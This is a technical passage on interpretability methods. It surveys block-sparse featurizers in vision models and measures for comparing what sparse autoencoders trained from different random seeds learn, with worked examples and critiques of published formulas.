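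Fel and colleagues tested three versions. The *vanilla* version has separate encoder and decoder weights. The *Grassmannian* version uses the same directions for both and keeps the directions within each block perpendicular. The *group lasso* version shrinks every block's length by a learned threshold, so short blocks become zero, and penalizes the blocks' total length.

In the Grassmannian version, z_g = γD_gx, where γ is one scale factor for all blocks. The squared length is therefore

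‖z_g‖² = γ² xᵀ(D_gᵀD_g)x

A block is like a composite latent with b equal eigenvalues, except that it also outputs its b coordinates. For a weekday block, these coordinates would indicate the day.

A block's directions can rotate within their subspace without changing the reconstruction, so Fel and colleagues run PCA on each block's contributions before plotting them.

They derive the design by assuming that each concept is either absent or uniformly distributed within a ball in its own subspace, and that the activation is the sum of the concepts present plus noise. For a fixed dictionary, the most probable code then minimises ½‖x − x̂‖² plus a constant times the number of active blocks. The assumption doesn't favour a ring over a filled disc, so one has to look for any curve in the plots.

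### Sums of subspaces and mixtures of subspaces

Fel and colleagues compared featurizers on simulated data with 128 known concepts in 128 dimensions. Half were lines and half were curved shapes that need at least two dimensions, so the simulation involves superposition. They matched each concept to the block whose firing best predicted its presence, then measured the share of the concept's variance that the block reconstructed. The three block-sparse versions scored between 0.93 and 0.97, compared with 0.53 for a TopK sparse autoencoder. The simulation follows the same additive model as the method, so this result checks that training works but is not evidence about real networks.

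The same test included two other recent methods for finding multi-dimensional units without labels. One of them, mixtures of factor analysers (MFA), divides activations into local regions, each with its own small subspace, and gives each token a probability of belonging to each region. MFA scored 0.38. It has trouble when a token carries two concepts. If the concepts contribute (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activation is (1, 1), but a weighted average with weights that sum to one can reach only points such as (0.5, 0.5). Older subspace clustering methods have a similar limitation because they assign each point to a single subspace.

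The other method, SMixAE, scored 0.71. Fel and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to its rectifier, which confines each unit to part of its subspace. Allowing negative values and selecting whole blocks raised the score to 0.85. For MFA, adding the learned subspaces instead of averaging them gave 0.88. These results suggest that additive combination and signed codes matter, at least when the data are sums of subspaces.

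### Blocks in image models

Fel and colleagues trained 288 featurizers on the last layer of DINOv3, a self-supervised image model, varying the block size, the number of blocks and the number of active blocks. Reconstruction always improves with larger blocks, so they compared the featurizers by *description length*, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. This includes the bits for which blocks are active, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary.

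Blocks save bits mainly because one label covers several directions. Specifying which 16 of 8,192 blocks are active takes 164 bits. If each block has three directions, specifying the 48 active directions separately would take 497 bits.

For the Grassmannian version, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. But each plotted comparison holds the number of blocks fixed, so a code with b = 3 has three times as many atoms as the ordinary code it is compared with. The bit count includes the bits needed for the extra numbers, but an ordinary dictionary with equally many atoms would be a fairer comparison. In the vanilla version, the best block size ranged from one to three, where a block size of one is an ordinary sparse code. Fel and colleagues consider the minima too shallow to support any particular value of b.

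Goodfire's post on *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) concludes that most concepts in vision models have two to four dimensions. This figure is the average *stable rank*, which is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of a block's covariance divided by the largest squared eigenvalue. The average levelled off near three even when blocks had 16 directions.

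The figure depends heavily on the measure. An entropy-based count from the same experiments gives about 10 of the 16 dimensions for the vanilla and Grassmannian versions. Stable rank gives little weight to all but the largest eigenvalues. For instance, a spectrum with one eigenvalue of 1 and fifteen of 0.35 has a stable rank of 2.8 and an entropy-based count of 15. The results support the claim that blocks use more than one dimension, but not a specific number such as three.

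To check what blocks represent, Fel and colleagues rendered twelve objects under a moving sun and ranked the blocks by how closely they followed the lighting. Across all the objects, the strength of one block tracked the amount of sunlight, and another block tracked cast shadow. This is good evidence that a block can represent a physical property, because the renderer supplies the property's true values. They ranked the blocks on the whole series, so testing the top blocks on objects left out of the ranking would give stronger evidence.

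Blocks also detected ImageNet classes better than single latents did, but the readout fits a direction within each block to the class labels, which is not possible with a single latent.

### A ring of curve orientations

InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has neurons that respond to curves at particular orientations. Single latents of a sparse autoencoder also cover only narrow ranges of angle, but Fel and colleagues found one 16-direction Grassmannian block that stayed active through the full 360°.

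As the curve turned, the block's contribution traced a closed loop. They split the loop into *harmonics*. The first goes round once per turn of the curve, the second twice and the third three times, and they accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance respectively. Each harmonic occupies a plane, so the three together need six dimensions. Orientation is a single angle, so in an idealised picture it would need only two dimensions.

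Random noise of the same strength put just 0.04% of the variance into each higher harmonic, which rules out noise as the source. However, a neuron that responds to a narrow range of angles has higher harmonics in its response, so a set of such neurons spread around the circle would also produce them. Fel and colleagues describe the separate SAE latents as an artefact of the method, but the network's own neurons also divide up the circle. That division is real, even though the block shows that the neurons' joint activity forms one loop.

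### Steering with a block

Fel and colleagues also trained blocks of 16 directions on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a model that generates images from text. They prompted it for a pretzel and held the pretzel block at a chosen value for four generation steps. Different values gave pretzels with different shapes. For hats and cups of coffee, they fitted a two-dimensional grid to the block's activations and generated one image per grid point. Neighbouring images were often similar, but the grid's two axes had no clear meaning.

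The evidence for steering consists of these grids of images. Fel and colleagues argue that the edits keep images realistic because they stay within densely populated parts of the block's subspace, and they treat this as a consequence of their assumptions. They could test it by scoring image quality and comparing the results with edits of the same size in random subspaces. The prompt already asks for the object, so the images mainly show that editing the block changes the object's appearance.

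All of these applications are to images. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would be a poor fit for language, where concepts may overlap, form hierarchies or change over time.

The table compares what the four main methods require in advance. None of the experiments described here isolates the effect of the analysis seed.

| Method | Number of dimensions | Shape | Labels | Other analysis seeds |
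|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues: clustering by direction | not fixed for a cluster, but the scores apply to planes | not fixed | none for the search; calendar positions for the interventions | none reported |
| Modell and colleagues: testing a distance | number of principal components kept for text embeddings | the analyst's metric space | a value for every input | none reported; the PCA needs no seed, and the years rely on one existing autoencoder |
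| Bhalla and colleagues: grouping by firing | not fixed | not fixed | none for the search; known values for evaluation | none reported; 25 autoencoders with different designs or settings |
| Fel and colleagues: block-sparse featurizers | at most b, the same for every block | not fixed within the subspace | none for training; lighting values to select blocks | none reported; one DINOv3 run for each setting |

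## Measures for comparing what two runs have learned

Rerunning any of these methods with another analysis seed is easier than deciding whether the two runs agree, because common measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of dictionaries. Some measures match individual latents, some compare the subspaces spanned by groups of latents, and one compares whole bilinear autoencoders in the lifted space. All of them assume that both runs analyze the same network, so that their atoms share the same axes.

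### Three latents, learned twice

Suppose run 1 learns three latents with the atoms e₁ = (1, 0, 0), e₂ = (0, 1, 0) and e₃ = (0, 0, 1), and run 2 learns

u₁ = (2, 2, −1)/3

u₂ = (−1, 2, 2)/3

u₃ = (2, −1, 2)/3

In a real network each atom would have hundreds of further entries, which are all zero here. The atoms in each run have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Their cosine similarities across the runs are:

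| | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 0.667 | −0.333 | 0.667 |
| e₂ | 0.667 | 0.667 | −0.333 |
| e₃ | −0.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The dictionaries from both runs span the same three-dimensional subspace, so either can reconstruct any point in it. For example, the point (1, 1, 0) is e₁ + e₂ in run 1 and (4/3)u₁ + (1/3)u₂ + (1/3)u₃ in run 2. Run 1 uses two latents and run 2 uses three, so dictionaries with the same span can differ in how sparsely they represent an activation.

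The earlier pair of runs in the weekday plane would be simpler, but its result is ambiguous because its atoms are 45° from their nearest counterparts. That is a cosine of 0.707, just above the 0.7 threshold that most studies use.

### Pairing latents by cosine

The simplest comparison, *nearest matching*, pairs each atom in run 1 with the atom in run 2 that has the highest cosine similarity to it. Several atoms in run 1 can share a counterpart in run 2, so if run 1 has learned two near-copies of an atom that run 2 has learned once, both copies count as matched.

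*Hungarian matching* pairs the latents one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. This can mean giving up a good individual match. Suppose run 1 has atoms at 37° and 100° in a plane, and run 2 has atoms at 0° and 63°. The best single match is between 37° and 63°, with a cosine of 0.90, but choosing that pair leaves 100° paired with 0°. Hungarian matching instead makes two pairs with a cosine of 0.80 each.

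In the three-latent example, every best cosine is 0.667 under either rule, so no latent passes a threshold of 0.7. Two different one-to-one pairings also have the same total cosine of 2. One pairs e₁ with u₁ and the other pairs it with u₃, so no single latent in run 2 is the counterpart of e₁.

The choice between nearest and Hungarian matching may matter little for large dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues use nearest matching because it takes much less computation and gives a result for each latent separately. When they tried Hungarian matching instead, 97.8% of the latents matched under either rule were matched under both.

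The choice of threshold can matter more. Two latents can count as the same at a cosine of 0.7, although their atoms are then 45.6° apart and only 49% of each atom's squared length lies along the other. In the example, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.66 raises the matched share from none to all. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold and found that the share of recurring latents changed for every type of sparse autoencoder, while the ranking of the types stayed the same. This result supports comparisons between autoencoders at one threshold more than it supports any particular percentage.

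Another choice is whether to keep the sign of the cosine. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) uses the absolute value, which would count run 2 as a perfect match even if it had learned −e₁, −e₂ and −e₃. For an ordinary sparse autoencoder, this overstates the similarity, because a ReLU latent that detects e₁ does not fire on activations along −e₁. For an atomic bilinear latent, the absolute value is correct, since (wᵀx)² is the same for w and −w.

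The atoms in these comparisons are usually decoder directions, which determine what a latent adds to the reconstruction. Whether the latent fires depends on its encoder direction and the sparsity rule. Jedryszek and Crook therefore also report a stricter measure, *shared features*. They match encoder directions and decoder directions separately, and count a latent only if it has the same counterpart in both matchings and both cosines exceed 0.7. This measure still leaves out the encoder's offsets and the competition among latents under TopK, so two matched latents may fire on different tokens.

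The percentage of latents shared across seeds also depends on which latents are counted. Jedryszek and Crook call a latent alive if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine above 0.1, which excludes latents that collapsed during training. In one of their settings, an autoencoder for images of handwritten digits, 12.5% of all latents were shared across seeds, compared with 22.5% of live ones. A training method that leaves many latents dead can raise the second figure without producing any more shared latents.

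### What cosine to expect by chance

Two random directions in d dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about √(2/(πd)). Jedryszek and Crook give this as 0.035 for d = 512 and use it to judge how much the atoms within one dictionary overlap. This average is too low a baseline for matching atoms across runs, because each atom is matched to the most similar of many candidates. Among 16,384 random directions in 512 dimensions, the one closest to a given atom has an absolute cosine of about 0.18, five times the average.

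The best signed cosine among n random directions is on average no more than √(2 ln n / d), so it grows slowly with the size of the dictionary. In the main setting of Gerasimov and colleagues, with 16,384 latents and 768 dimensions, the average is about 0.14. A mean best cosine of 0.3 would be well above chance even if no latent had a match by the usual threshold. The probability that any of 16,384 random directions reaches a cosine of 0.7 is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

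The calculation assumes that atoms can point anywhere in 768 dimensions. Accidental matches are much more likely if two runs have both placed their atoms for some concept in the same plane. Two randomly oriented atoms in that plane pass the threshold 25% of the time, and if run 2 has five random atoms there, an atom from run 1 has a 77% chance of matching at least one of them. Latents can therefore appear to recur because a small shared subspace leaves little room for them to differ.

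### How often a latent comes back

Comparing two runs gives a yes or no for each latent. To tell a latent that recurs reliably from one that was lucky once, Gerasimov and colleagues use more runs. They choose one run as the *anchor*, train N others with different seeds, and count the runs Xᵢ in which some latent has a cosine of at least 0.7 with latent i of the anchor. The estimated *reappearance probability* is

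p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / N

The average of p̂ over all the anchor's latents is the share of them that have a match in a typical other run. The spread of p̂ around this average is more informative, because an average of 0.5 could mean that half the latents always return and half never do, or that every latent returns half the time. An analyst could pick out a reliable set of latents only in the first case.

Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. Their main experiment has 95 comparison runs, so an unstable latent has four matches or fewer. This many runs makes the label fairly dependable, since a latent with a true match probability of 0.1 would be labelled unstable by chance only about 3% of the time. With five comparison runs, the same latent would have no matches 59% of the time, and the analyst could not then distinguish it from one that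 never reappears.

In the three-latent example, each latent has a reappearance probability of zero if all the other runs learn the triple u₁, u₂, u₃. More runs would make that result more certain but would not show that the same subspace recurs in every run.

The measure still uses the threshold and one-directional matching. It also weights all latents equally, whether they fire on one token in ten or one in a million. An average weighted by firing frequency would describe a typical active latent and could be quite different from the unweighted average.

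### Principal angles and projection overlap

*Principal angles* measure how two subspaces differ, regardless of which atoms are chosen to span them. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen, until the smaller subspace has no dimensions left.

The calculation has three steps:

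1. Choose perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace, and write them as the columns of two matrices, U and V.
2. Multiply to get UᵀV, the table of cosines between the two sets.
3. Compute the singular values of this table. They are the cosines of the principal angles.

In the example, UᵀV is the table given earlier. Its rows are perpendicular and have length one, so all its singular values are 1 and all three principal angles are zero. The two runs agree perfectly by this measure, although no latent has a match in the other run.

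If two subspaces differ slightly, the principal angles show where. For example, if one plane is spanned by e₁ and e₂, and another by e₁ and a vector 30° from e₂ towards e₃, their principal angles are 0° and 30°. The planes share the direction e₁, and their remaining directions are 30° apart.

A single score is often more convenient. The *projection overlap* of two r-dimensional subspaces is the average squared cosine of their principal angles:

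overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / r

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all the entries. It is also the average share of squared length that remains when the vectors in V are projected onto U. The score is 1 for the three-latent example and (1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.875 for the two planes.

Two random r-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an average overlap of r/d. A random direction's squared length is spread evenly over the d axes on average, so an average fraction r/d of it lies in any given r-dimensional subspace. For three dimensions out of 1,024, the expected overlap is 0.3%.

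Averaging the cosines without squaring them gives another score between 0 and 1. *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) uses this score to compare the subspaces of a network's weights in which training from two different seeds left perturbations almost unchanged. For small subspaces with more than one dimension, the chance level is about 0.85√(r/d), which is much higher than r/d. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a thousand-dimensional space score about 0.085, compared with 0.01 when the cosines are squared. "Subspace similarity" scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

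Belrose and Scherlis also had no natural cutoff for the number of directions in their subspace, so they repeated the comparison over a range of dimensions and plotted each result beside the result for a random subspace of the same size. The same precaution makes sense for activations, because the number of directions that "matter" for a concept usually depends on a cutoff.

Large subspaces overlap regardless of what the runs have learned. Two 600-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space must share at least 432 dimensions, and a random pair overlaps by 78%. A whole sparse dictionary normally spans all of activation space, so two of them have an overlap of 1 even if all their atoms are random. The comparison therefore has to be made on a selected group of latents.

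The chance level depends on how the analyst selects the group. Suppose three latents in run 1 span a subspace of interest, and the analyst searches run 2 for the three latents closest to it. With 16,384 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the best three would overlap the subspace by about 0.03, seven times the 0.004 expected for three atoms chosen in advance. A fair baseline therefore has to repeat the search on random atoms.

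Random directions are also a weak baseline when activations vary mostly within part of the space. If both runs place all their atoms in the same 100 of 768 dimensions, random ten-dimensional subspaces within that region overlap by 10%, compared with 1.3% in the full space. Drawing the random atoms from a distribution with the same covariance as the real ones would account for this.

### Subspaces of different sizes

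The online viewer for bilinear latents uses a variant that allows for different numbers of dimensions. Dooms and colleagues rank a latent's neighbours by

‖UᵢᵀUⱼ‖² / √(rᵢrⱼ)

where the columns of Uᵢ are the eigenvectors of latent i and rᵢ is their number. They use it within one dictionary, but it works equally well between runs. A line inside a plane scores 1/√2 = 0.71, although the plane contains the line completely. Dividing by the smaller of the two dimensions would give 1. The viewer's version is a reasonable compromise for a list of neighbours, but someone who wants to know whether run 2 has found everything in run 1's subspace should use the principal angles, which are all zero when one subspace contains the other.

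This score does not depend on the eigenvalues. A latent that computes x₁² + x₂² and one that computes x₁² − x₂² have the same two eigenvectors and therefore an overlap of 1, yet the first is constant on circles and the second on hyperbolas. An eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 0.001 also counts as much as one with an eigenvalue of 1. One can instead compare what two quadratic latents compute by taking the cosine between their matrices, ⟨Wᵢ, Wⱼ⟩/(‖Wᵢ‖‖Wⱼ‖), which is zero for x₁² + x₂² and x₁² − x₂².

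### Cross-run explained variance

Large groups of atoms have no sharp boundary between the directions they cover and those they do not. For this case Gerasimov and colleagues use a measure that takes the directions in order of importance. Let X⁽ᵃ⁾ be the matrix whose columns are the selected atoms from run a, such as its unstable latents. The first r left singular vectors of X⁽ᵃ⁾ span the r-dimensional subspace that captures as much of the atoms' squared length as possible, and P⁽ᵃ⁾ projects onto it. Applied to the corresponding atoms X⁽ˢ⁾ from another run s, this gives the *cross-run explained variance*:

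EV(a → s) = ‖P⁽ᵃ⁾X⁽ˢ⁾‖² / ‖X⁽ˢ⁾‖²

This measure is the share of run s's atoms that lies within the leading r-dimensional subspace of run a. For each r, run s's own leading subspace gives the highest possible value, and a random subspace gives r/d on average. At r = d the measure is always 1. The comparison is informative only when r is small enough to leave a wide gap between the maximum and the random average. A value close to the maximum then means that the runs share their leading directions.

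The three-latent example scores 1 at r = 3. At r = 2 it scores 0.667 in both directions of comparison, the same as each run scores with its own atoms. The atoms in a run are perpendicular and equally long, so no two directions in the subspace are more important than any others.

The "variance" in cross-run explained variance is that of the atoms, not the activations. Each atom has length one, so a latent that almost never fires counts as much as one that fires constantly. The measure also gives more weight to directions that many atoms share. For example, if run 1 has nine atoms along e₁ and one along e₂, while run 2 has nine along e₁ and one along e₃, the cross-run explained variance at r = 2 is 0.9, but the two planes have a projection overlap of only 0.5. High explained variance can thus come from a single crowded direction that both runs share. Reporting the projection overlap as well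 would reveal this.

### Frobenius similarity of two bilinear autoencoders

Whole bilinear dictionaries are worth comparing because those from two runs could span very different subspaces. At d = 1,024, 8,192 latents span at most 1.6% of the dimensions of the symmetric lifted space.

Dooms and Gauderis define their measure through the complete map from input to reconstruction. Let B be the matrix whose rows are the unrolled atoms, so that X̂ = BᵀBX, and write A for BᵀB. The *Frobenius similarity* of two autoencoders is

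2Tr(AᵀA′) / (‖A‖² + ‖A′‖²)

where Tr(AᵀA′) multiplies matching entries of A and A′ and adds the results. It equals 1 if the two maps are identical and 0 if the latents of one run are all perpendicular to those of the other.

A has more than a trillion entries at d = 1,024, but nobody has to write it out. Let M = BB′ᵀ be the table of overlaps between the latents of the two runs, and K = BBᵀ the table within one run. Then Tr(AᵀA′) = ‖M‖² and ‖A‖² = ‖K‖², so

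similarity = 2‖M‖² / (‖K‖² + ‖K′‖²)

For latents with one hidden unit, each entry of M is a product of two ordinary dot products, (lᵢᵀl′ⱼ)(rᵢᵀr′ⱼ), as in the kernel trick.

Now let the six atoms of the example become rank-1 quadratic latents, eᵢeᵢᵀ in run 1 and uⱼuⱼᵀ in run 2. Their overlaps are the squares of the earlier cosines, 0.444 or 0.111. Squaring once more and adding gives

‖M‖² = 6 × (4/9)² + 3 × (1/9)² = 11/9

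Within each run the latents don't overlap, so ‖K‖² = ‖K′‖² = 3. The similarity is 2 × (11/9)/6 = 0.407.

The two autoencoders have identical input subspaces but a similarity of only 0.407, because the principal angles between their spans in the lifted space are 0°, 70.5° and 70.5°. In either run, the three latents add up to x₁² + x₂² + x₃², so the runs share this squared distance but differ in most of the rest. For example, no latent in run 1 contains the product x₁x₂, whereas every latent in run 2 does. Two triples of perpendicular atoms with random orientations in the same three-dimensional subspace would have an average similarity of 0.6, so 0.407 is low even for runs that share only their input subspace.

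Agreement in the lifted space is stricter than agreement between input subspaces. Two dictionaries with the same lifted span also have the same input span, but two with the same input span can still differ in their lifted spans. The abstract by Dooms and colleagues describes their result as recovery of "the same input subspace", which understates how strict the measure is, because any two whole dictionaries would normally span the same input subspace.

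Rotations among the latents do not change Frobenius similarity. If one run learns x₁² and x₂² and the other learns (x₁² + x₂²)/√2 and (x₁² − x₂²)/√2, then A is the same matrix in both, so the similarity is 1, although every cross-run pair of latents has an overlap of only 0.707 in absolute value. Two autoencoders with a high score reconstruct similarly but may have no latents in common.

For orthogonal projections onto k dimensions, the measure equals the projection overlap in the lifted space. Random subspaces of 8,192 dimensions would then score 1.6% on average. Random rank-1 atoms score slightly higher, about 2.3%, because their matrices have only non-negative eigenvalues and all share some of the squared distance.

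Three properties can affect the result in practice:

- *Scale.* If A′ = 2A, the two maps differ only in size and the similarity is 0.8. Dividing Tr(AᵀA′) by ‖A‖‖A′‖ instead would give 1.
- *The order of L and R.* Exchanging l and r leaves a latent's value unchanged, but turns lrᵀ into rlᵀ. With l = e₁ and r = e₂, both versions compute x₁x₂ and their overlap is zero. Replacing each atom by its symmetric part first makes the two versions identical, as they should be.
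- *The data.* The calculation uses only the weights, which Dooms and Gauderis present as a strength because the result is exact and needs no sample of text. It also means that all directions in the lifted space count equally. Suppose two autoencoders have 100 perpendicular latents each and share 99. Their similarity is 0.99, even if the remaining latent supplies half the reconstruction on real tokens.

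Comparing the two reconstructions on a sample of activations would show whether the last problem matters, but the results would depend on the sample.

| Measure | What it does not depend on | Chance level | Three-latent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best cosine, nearest or Hungarian | order of the latents, how often they fire | 0.14 for the best of 16,384 signed cosines at d = 768 | 0.667 |
| Reappearance probability at 0.7 | how far a cosine is from the threshold | practically 0 in 768 dimensions; 0.25 for one random atom in a shared plane | 0 |
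| Principal angles | choice of atoms within the subspace | average cosine of about 0.85√(r/d) for small subspaces | all 0° |
| Projection overlap | choice of atoms within the subspace | r/d | 1 |
| Cross-run explained variance | how often the latents fire | r/d | 1 at r = 3 |
| Frobenius similarity with A = BᵀB | rotations among the latents, the data | 1.6% for random 8,192-dimensional subspaces at d = 1,024 | 0.407 |

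### The formulas as printed

The 2026 paper by Dooms and colleagues prints the Frobenius similarity with K in place of A:

2Tr(KᵀK′) / (‖K‖² + ‖K′‖²), where K = WWᵀ

W is the matrix that the 2025 paper calls B. The denominator is the same as before, since ‖K‖ = ‖A‖, but the numerator differs. K contains only overlaps within one run. Tr(KᵀK′) multiplies, for example, the overlap of latents 1 and 2 in one run by the overlap of latents 1 and 2 in the other, so it never compares a latent from one run with a latent from the other.

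In the three-latent example, K and K′ are both the identity matrix, so the printed formula gives 1 instead of 0.407. It would also give 1 if run 2 had learned three latents in entirely different dimensions, where the version with A gives 0. The printed formula gives 1 for any two dictionaries of the same size if the latents within each are perpendicular and have length one.

The printed formula also depends on the order of the latents, which has no meaning in these autoencoders. For example, a dictionary might have three unit-length latents, with the first two overlapping by 0.5 and the third perpendicular to both. Reordering them so that the first and third overlap gives a similarity of 0.857 between the dictionary and itself.

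The simplest explanation is a notation error. Dooms and colleagues describe the measure as a comparison of the "global subspace" that the latents span, which fits A but not K, and the 2025 paper defines it with A. If their code used A, the published values measure what the text says they do. If it used K, high values would show only that the latents within each run overlap in similar patterns. It would be wrong to dismiss the values because of the printed formula, since we can't tell from it which matrix the code used. The code is public, so readers can check the function that produced the published heatmap.

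The heatmap also includes a randomly initialized autoencoder as a control, but a low score for it would not help distinguish the two versions. With 16,384 hidden units and orthogonal initialization, the atoms of an untrained atomic autoencoder have a squared length of about 1/256. Trained atoms have length one, so the difference in scale alone would bring either version close to zero.

For single latents, Dooms and colleagues print a Hungarian similarity:

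‖WᵀPW′‖ / ‖W′ᵀW′‖

P is the one-to-one pairing that maximizes the total overlap Tr(WᵀPW′). This is a sensible way to choose the pairs, but the score has the same flaw as the printed Frobenius formula. For dictionaries of perpendicular, unit-length latents, its numerator and denominator both equal √k for any pairing, so the score is always 1. In the example, the matched latents have an average overlap of 0.444.

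The corresponding formula in the 2025 paper divides by the cross-run table instead:

‖B′PBᵀ‖ / ‖BᵀB′‖

In this formula the latents are the columns of B, so BᵀB′ is the k by k table called M above. The formula gives exactly 1 when an autoencoder is compared with itself, so it can't have produced the self-similarities between 0.65 and 0.8 that Dooms and Gauderis report. They also explain why their values fall below 1. In the three-latent example the formula gives 1.57, and for unrelated dictionaries the score grows without limit as the denominator approaches zero.

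Their verbal description fits the reported numbers better. It defines the measure as how much of the norm of M the best pairing recovers. Taken literally, this is the square root of the sum of the squared matched entries, divided by ‖M‖. Under this reading, an autoencoder with overlapping latents scores below 1 against itself, as they report, and the three-latent example scores 0.70.

This version also has a weakness, because it measures how concentrated the agreement is rather than how much agreement there is. If run 1 learns e₁, e₂ and e₃ and run 2 learns e₁ and two atoms in unrelated dimensions, M has only one nonzero entry. The best pairing includes that entry, so the score is 1 even though only one latent in three was reproduced. The average cosine between the matched matrices would be 0.333, and it is easy to interpret for any kind of dictionary.

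## What changes when a sparse autoencoder is retrained from another seed

In January 2025, Paulo and Belrose reported that two sparse autoencoders that differ only in their random seed can share fewer than half of their latents. Later studies with many more runs found that some latents return almost every time and others almost never, and that those that return account for most of the reconstruction. It is less clear whether the latents that rarely return describe one shared subspace in different ways. That possibility matters most for rings and other multi-dimensional structure.

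### From two runs to nine

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M, a small language model. Every run used the same 8 billion tokens. Under the strict rule, which requires both encoder and decoder directions to match, two runs shared 42% of their latents. The cosine similarities fell into a high group and a low group, so most latents had either a close counterpart in the other run or nothing similar.

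The share was 30% for an autoencoder with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. This result does not isolate the effect of the larger network, because the dictionary was also four times as large, and on Pythia the share fell as the dictionary grew. A blog post on the work by EleutherAI, both authors' research group, gives 53% for a pair of TopK runs, so the exact percentage should not carry much weight.

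With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in one run had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each run, only about 1% would have no match in any of the eight. Latents must therefore differ widely in how likely they are to recur.

Some of the unmatched latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatically generated explanation predicted with 0.865 accuracy where it fired. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to scattered characters inside words, and their alignment was only 0.10. The second run may not have learned the concept, or it may have split it among several latents, which one-to-one matching cannot detect.

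### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token, and was trained on 1 billion tokens. On average, a latent reappeared in another run with a probability of about 0.75. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

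By Gerasimov and colleagues' own figures, 38% of latents lie between the stable and unstable groups, though they describe this share as relatively few. For the overall average to be 0.75, those latents must have reappeared in about 60% of runs on average. Stability is therefore more gradual than the two labels suggest. In their comparison of layers, they also report different figures for the same layer and dictionary size, 45% stable and 8% unstable, without explaining the difference.

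An average of 0.75 is much higher than 42%, but the two studies used different networks and took activations from different places. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match.

### What the unstable latents contribute

Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues set either N random stable latents or 4N random unstable latents to zero. They then measured *explained variance*, the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. Removing the unstable latents barely reduced it, while removing a quarter as many stable ones reduced it much more. When they put the altered reconstructions back into GPT-2, its next-token predictions also barely worsened without the unstable latents, but worsened much more without the stable ones.

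The factor of four makes this a demanding test, because 4N unstable latents fire about 1.6 times as often in total as N stable ones. The result also suggests why some latents are unstable. If a latent hardly affects the loss, the loss only weakly favors one version of it over another. But a latent for a rare word could have a small average effect and still be essential whenever that word occurs.

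Many unstable latents respond to spelling. Among latents with reasonably accurate automatic explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones. For "phrase", the figures were 4% and 32%. One unstable latent responded to words starting with "Tor", while one stable latent responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 latents as stable or unstable.

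### How the autoencoder's design affects agreement

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the comparison for five types of autoencoder, all with 16,384 latents on the same layer. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a whole batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well under several such limits. JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent.

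| Type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with absolute-value penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with absolute-value penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
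| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With about 60 active latents, the ReLU autoencoder is far more stable than TopK but reconstructs less accurately. The trade-off that Gerasimov and colleagues see between stability and reconstruction can't fully explain the difference in stability, because TopK with 32 active latents has about nine times as many unstable latents as ReLU with 91, even though their explained variance is nearly the same. JumpReLU with 93 active latents reconstructs as well as TopK with 80 and has a third as many unstable latents.

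Some of the instability therefore seems specific to TopK. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU autoencoders more consistent. They suggest that the cause may be TopK's discontinuity, since a tiny change in the weights can move a latent out of the top k and set its value to zero.

Raising k from 32 to 80 lowered the stable share from 62% to 50%, and Paulo and Belrose also found that stability fell as k rose. They also concluded that larger autoencoders differ more between seeds, but later results are mixed. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable share fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

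### Training for longer

When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the number of training tokens from 10 million to 10 billion, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off near 8%, compared with about 10% at 1 billion tokens. The stable share was still growing slowly. Short training therefore does not fully explain the instability.

Reconstruction stabilizes with much less training data than the latents do. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was generally very close to the reference by 25 million tokens. Under the strict encoder-and-decoder rule, however, 2% of latents matched at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.

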